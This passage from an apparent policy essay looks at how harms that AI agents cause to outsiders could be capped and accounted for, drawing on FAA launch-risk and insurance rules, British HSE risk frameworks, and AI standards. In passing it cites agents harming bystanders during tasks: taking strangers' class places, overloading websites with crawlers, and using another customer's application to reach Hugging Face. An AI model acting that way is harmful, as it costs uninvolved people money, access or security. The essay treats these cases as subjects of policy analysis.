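| Separate accounts | +$295 and −$925 | +$132.50 and −$462.50 | None |
| Cap of $200 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Don't run it |

With separate accounts, someone still has to decide how much outsiders may lose for the principal's benefit and what precautions the principal owes them. Regulators of dangerous industries have had to make such decisions about deaths and injuries.

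### Public risk from rocket launches

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. Since March 2026 it has done all of this licensing under a single set of rules, known as Part 450 (FAA (2026) describes the change as a way to cut costs while keeping the public safe). The limits on public risk are in the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. These were the limits in August 2026, where a casualty means a death or serious injury:

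| Who is at risk | Expected casualties in the whole group, per launch | Chance of becoming a casualty for any one person, per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Neighbouring operations personnel | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Neighbouring operations personnel are people who have essential jobs at the launch site or an adjacent one but aren't involved in the launch. They know about it in advance, which may be one reason their limits are looser.

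Like the $200 cap, these limits don't depend on what the launch is worth, so an operator with a more valuable satellite has to meet the same numbers.

An account for AI agents could use both group and individual limits, because each catches losses the other misses. For example, it could cap outsiders' total losses at $200 and any one person's at $10. Removing the stranger from the gym waitlist cost one person about $15, so it would exceed the individual limit. The early booking cost 19 members $1.50 each, or $28.50 in all, and would exceed neither limit. An agent that cost 2,000 people 50 cents each would stay within the individual limit, but the $1,000 total would exceed the group limit.

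Industry has pressed the FAA to relax its limits. An FAA advisory committee's report, *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, asks the agency to consider raising them. It complains, among other things, that the FAA began counting risk to ships outside the launch and landing areas without raising the limits. Some launches that met the old rules might therefore fail the new ones.

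A similar dispute would arise over agents. Counting a new group of victims makes an unchanged cap stricter, so principals would ask for a higher cap or try to keep the group out. Regulators can also leave out whole kinds of harm. According to the FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026), a rule proposed in July would let the agency waive environmental laws it considers unnecessary for launches, while keeping requirements that protect public safety and property.

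### Insurance for people on the ground

Launch operators must also show that they can pay for third-party claims, normally by buying insurance. Under the eCFR's *§ 440.9 Insurance requirements for licensed or permitted activities*, the FAA sets the amount for each operator based on the maximum probable loss. It can require up to $500 million or the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. A separate requirement of up to $100 million covers government property.

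The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns that the maximum probable loss isn't the maximum possible loss, so claims can exceed the insurance. Taxpayers carry some of this risk, because eCFR rules provide for the government to pay up to $1.5 billion more, adjusted for inflation since 1989, if Congress supplies the money. SpaceNews reported that the annual defence bill extended this arrangement from September 2025 to September 2028.

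When a cap is combined with compulsory insurance, the cap limits the risk even if no victim ever sues, and the insurance makes it likely that an injured person who does sue will be paid. But the insurance covers only bodily injury and property damage. A similar rule for AI agents would not help the gym member or a website owner with a larger server bill unless it also covered financial losses.

The FAA knows who is launching and when, and engineers can model how debris falls. A regulator of agents would lack these advantages, because an agent's user needs no licence and the harm may depend on which flaw the agent happens to find.

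### Stricter limits for the public than for workers

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives outsiders more protection than insiders. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, sets the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. HSE still relies on this framework and says its principles haven't changed.

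One argument for the tenfold difference is that workers are paid, usually know about the hazard and can look for another job. A family living beside a chemical plant may have none of these advantages. Principals and bystanders differ similarly, since the principal chose the agent and receives the $400.

HSE describes three pure approaches to deciding how much risk is acceptable. The first gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, which works like a cap. The second compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, much like counting everyone's losses. The third requires the best available technology. HSE finds fault with each. Rights-based limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, cost comparisons set no upper limit on risk, and a technology standard could require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines plant.

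HSE's own framework combines the three. Above the upper limit, a risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below about one in a million a year, HSE usually asks for little more. Between these limits, businesses must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, shows how "grossly disproportionate" might be quantified. It valued preventing one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that businesses near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the benefit. That is like multiplying other people's losses by 10 when choosing precautions. If an agent cost outsiders $190, just under a $200 cap, its principal might then have to spend $300 to prevent $50 of harm. If the agent cost them only $20,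 its principal probably wouldn't have to take a $300 precaution.

HSE also says that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, the fatality rate among construction workers was 1 in 21,438. The duty to keep looking for reasonable precautions has most of the practical effect. If agents' harm were capped, routine measures such as confirming cancellations could likewise prevent more harm than the cap.

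### Whose harm AI risk standards count

Three well-known standards for AI risk cover losses beyond an organisation's own. The broadest is probably the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It lists harm to people (including groups and society as a whole), organisations and ecosystems. Organisations that follow it estimate how likely and how large the effects are, but decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. They would have something like separate accounts without a cap.

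NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Misinformation and climate change largely harm third parties, so organisations that use the revised text as a checklist may record fewer third-party losses.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society, including through uses that the organisation can foresee but didn't intend. Like NIST's framework, it sets no numerical limit on harm.

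The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, including a bystander's. Some organisations that use these systems, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on the rights of people likely to be affected. But "high-risk" mainly covers safety components of regulated products and listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that books gym classes or looks for dishwasher pumps would normally fall outside the category. A website owner would also struggle to show that server costs are such a risk.

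None of the three would require someone like Bird to record the losses his agent causes other people. The NIST and ISO guidance is voluntary and written for organisations. The AI Act exempts individuals from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The companies that supply the AI may still have duties, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks. Those are large-scale harms, so the assessments are unlikely to cover a stranger losing a place in a pilates class.

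The personal exemption is understandable because few people would fill in an impact assessment before asking an agent to book a class. It made more sense when one person's private activity could affect only a few others, but a household agent can now send thousands of requests or contact every seller in a city.

### Victims nobody can identify

An account needs an estimate of the harm, which can be made without knowing the victims' names. Launch operators estimate casualties from where people are likely to be, and Alice could count the cyclists on Bob's route. A supplier could sample its agents' cancellations and check how many affected somebody else's booking.

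Losses are harder to estimate when they fall on people whose involvement nobody foresaw, such as the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face. An honest account might give a range, though a principal would be tempted to use the low end. US federal rules for space launches (eCFR) require accurate data and a statistically valid analysis, with results at least as cautious as past mishaps and tests suggest. A similar requirement would work for common tasks, such as booking and scraping, once suppliers had enough records, but it would be less useful for an agent doing something new.

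The information may also be split between parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone. The service's operator can see the traffic and measure the damage, but can't tell whose account is behind it. The agent's user might never learn about the damage.

One remedy in the paper is to put a distinctive piece of text in what the agent reads, so that the company supplying the model can search its records for the account that received it. This should identify careless users, who pass the text on without filtering it. It helps much less against someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer, because no outside supplier has records to search.

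### Harms without a price

The launch rules show that a regulator can limit harm without putting a dollar value on it, since their risk limits are set in casualties. The FAA uses a dollar value, $3 million per casualty, only when it works out how much insurance to require. FAA advisers have recommended keeping that figure.

An outsiders' account could work the same way, with separate lines for records opened, bookings cancelled and dollars lost, and a cap on each. Nobody would have to decide what a stranger's privacy is worth before limiting an agent to opening, say, ten strangers' records in a test.

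The difficulty returns when a choice reduces one harm and increases another. If one way of testing software exposes 100 people's records and another takes a website offline for an hour, somebody has to compare the two. HSE acknowledges a similar problem with deaths, since there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, for example, a child's death with an elderly person's. A dollar figure lets people who disagree with the chosen weights see them, but it doesn't solve the problem.

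Some losses occur even if the feared event never does. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that the mere possibility of a catastrophe causes losses through fear and society's response. Hugging Face's users had to replace their access tokens whether or not anyone misused them. A risk account that includes only proven misuse would leave out that work.

### Small losses from many agents

Limiting the risk from each launch doesn't limit the total risk, which grows with the number of launches. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and expects as many as 507 a year by 2036. If every operation posed the maximum permitted risk to the public, expected casualties would rise from about one every 49 years to one every 20 under the same limit.

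The FAA has suggested an annual risk budget for the whole industry, with limits for each mission based on what the vehicle can do. Its advisory committee didn't reach agreement on the idea.

The problem is worse for agents because they are easy to copy. If 10,000 agents each cost outsiders just under $200, every one would comply with the cap, but together they would cause almost $2 million of harm. A principal could also split the $1,000 agent's work among five agents that each cost outsiders $200. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to everything a principal delegates in a year. Gooen's suggestion that a person should review any decision with more than $10,000 at stake has a similar gap, because 1,000 cancelled queue places at $15 each would total $15,000 without triggering a review.

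Many small losses may also occur at once. HSE recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society won't accept. For a single major industrial site, it proposes a separate limit, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A supplier of agents might need a comparable limit for a faulty update that makes thousands of agents try to take other people's bookings in the same week.

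Adding up each agent's losses can also give the wrong total when agents cause harm in combination. Suppose a website can cope with either of two crawlers alone, but both together slow it down and cost it $600. Each crawler's principal could truthfully say that the harm wouldn't have happened without the other crawler. Entering $600 in both accounts counts the loss twice, and entering zero in both leaves it out. Entering $300 in each gives the right total, but $600 is the right figure for deciding whether to wait, because either principal could prevent the whole loss by waiting until the other had finished.

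*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a more general method. For each harmful event, it gives every party in the chain a responsibility score between 0 and 1 on each of several dimensions. An accountant would still have to convert these scores into shares that add up to one before using them to divide a bill. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without dividing the blame among its employees. That would suit a company that runs 50 agents, but it doesn't help with the two crawlers, whose principals are unconnected.

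### Benefits to other outsiders

Some agents help one group of outsiders while harming another. If the agent in the example also gave other outsiders $700 in benefits, the total for everyone would rise from −$630 to +$70. Someone who judges the agent by that total would now approve of it, although the people who lost $1,000 would be no better off.

Separate accounts could hide the same problem if they had only one line for outsiders, which would now show −$225 instead of −$925. It is better to list gains and losses separately and subtract one from the other only when they go to the same people. The same applies to the cap. If the benefits were $850, outsiders' net loss before compensation would be $150, so a cap on net losses would allow the agent, while a cap on gross losses would still forbid it.

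A gross cap can be too strict when the principal is willing to pay. Suppose the agent is worth $5,000 and its principal offers the victims the full $1,000 in advance. If the losses are financial and the victims freely accept, nobody is worse off and the principal still gains $3,970. The cap should exclude losses that people have agreed to bear in exchange for payment. It should exclude physical injuries much less readily, and it shouldn't exclude losses merely because the victims could sue later.

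### Who could keep each account

Principals have little reason to record losses they don't bear, and recording them could increase their liability. If a principal writes down an estimate that its agent does $1,000 of harm, the victims could use that estimate to help prove their claims. If this raised the share of the harm that the principal expects to pay for from 7.5% to 20%, its expected liability would rise from $75 to $200.

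Businesses must report certain incidents, including some near misses, to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE also receives more than 40,000 reports a year about health and safety issues from workers, the public and others. Outsiders could report harm by AI agents in the same way, but only if they knew that an agent was involved.

Shi and DiFranzo, who suggested the identifier for affected outsiders, would give other people different parts of the record. A developer may need every step the agent took, while an auditor may need to know which permissions the agent had and which version of the company's policy applied.

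| Account | Who could keep it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's direct losses | The principal | Leaves out everyone else |
| Expected liability | The principal or an insurer | Leaves out harm that leads to no claim |
| Outsiders' losses from each agent | The agent's supplier | May lose customers or face claims if the figure is high |
| Losses at a website or booking service | The service's operator | May exaggerate, and may not know whose agent it was |
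| Total across suppliers | A regulator | Depends on other people's figures |

For personal agents, only the supplier can realistically keep the account of outsiders' losses. It sees the same kinds of task thousands of times and could work out an average loss for each. It could then warn a user that a cancellation will probably cost someone else $15, or block the cancellation if the user has reached the cap.

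A supplier's figures would need checking, and the agent that did the work shouldn't do it. Only four of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly described a check independent of the component that had acted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk, so outsiders can't check much either.

The supplier and the affected service could compare their records, as a buyer and a seller can after a sale. If both sets of logs show that an agent sent a website 1,600 requests, the two parties don't have to argue about the number. They may still disagree about whether each request cost the site 4 cents, and neither is a neutral judge of that.
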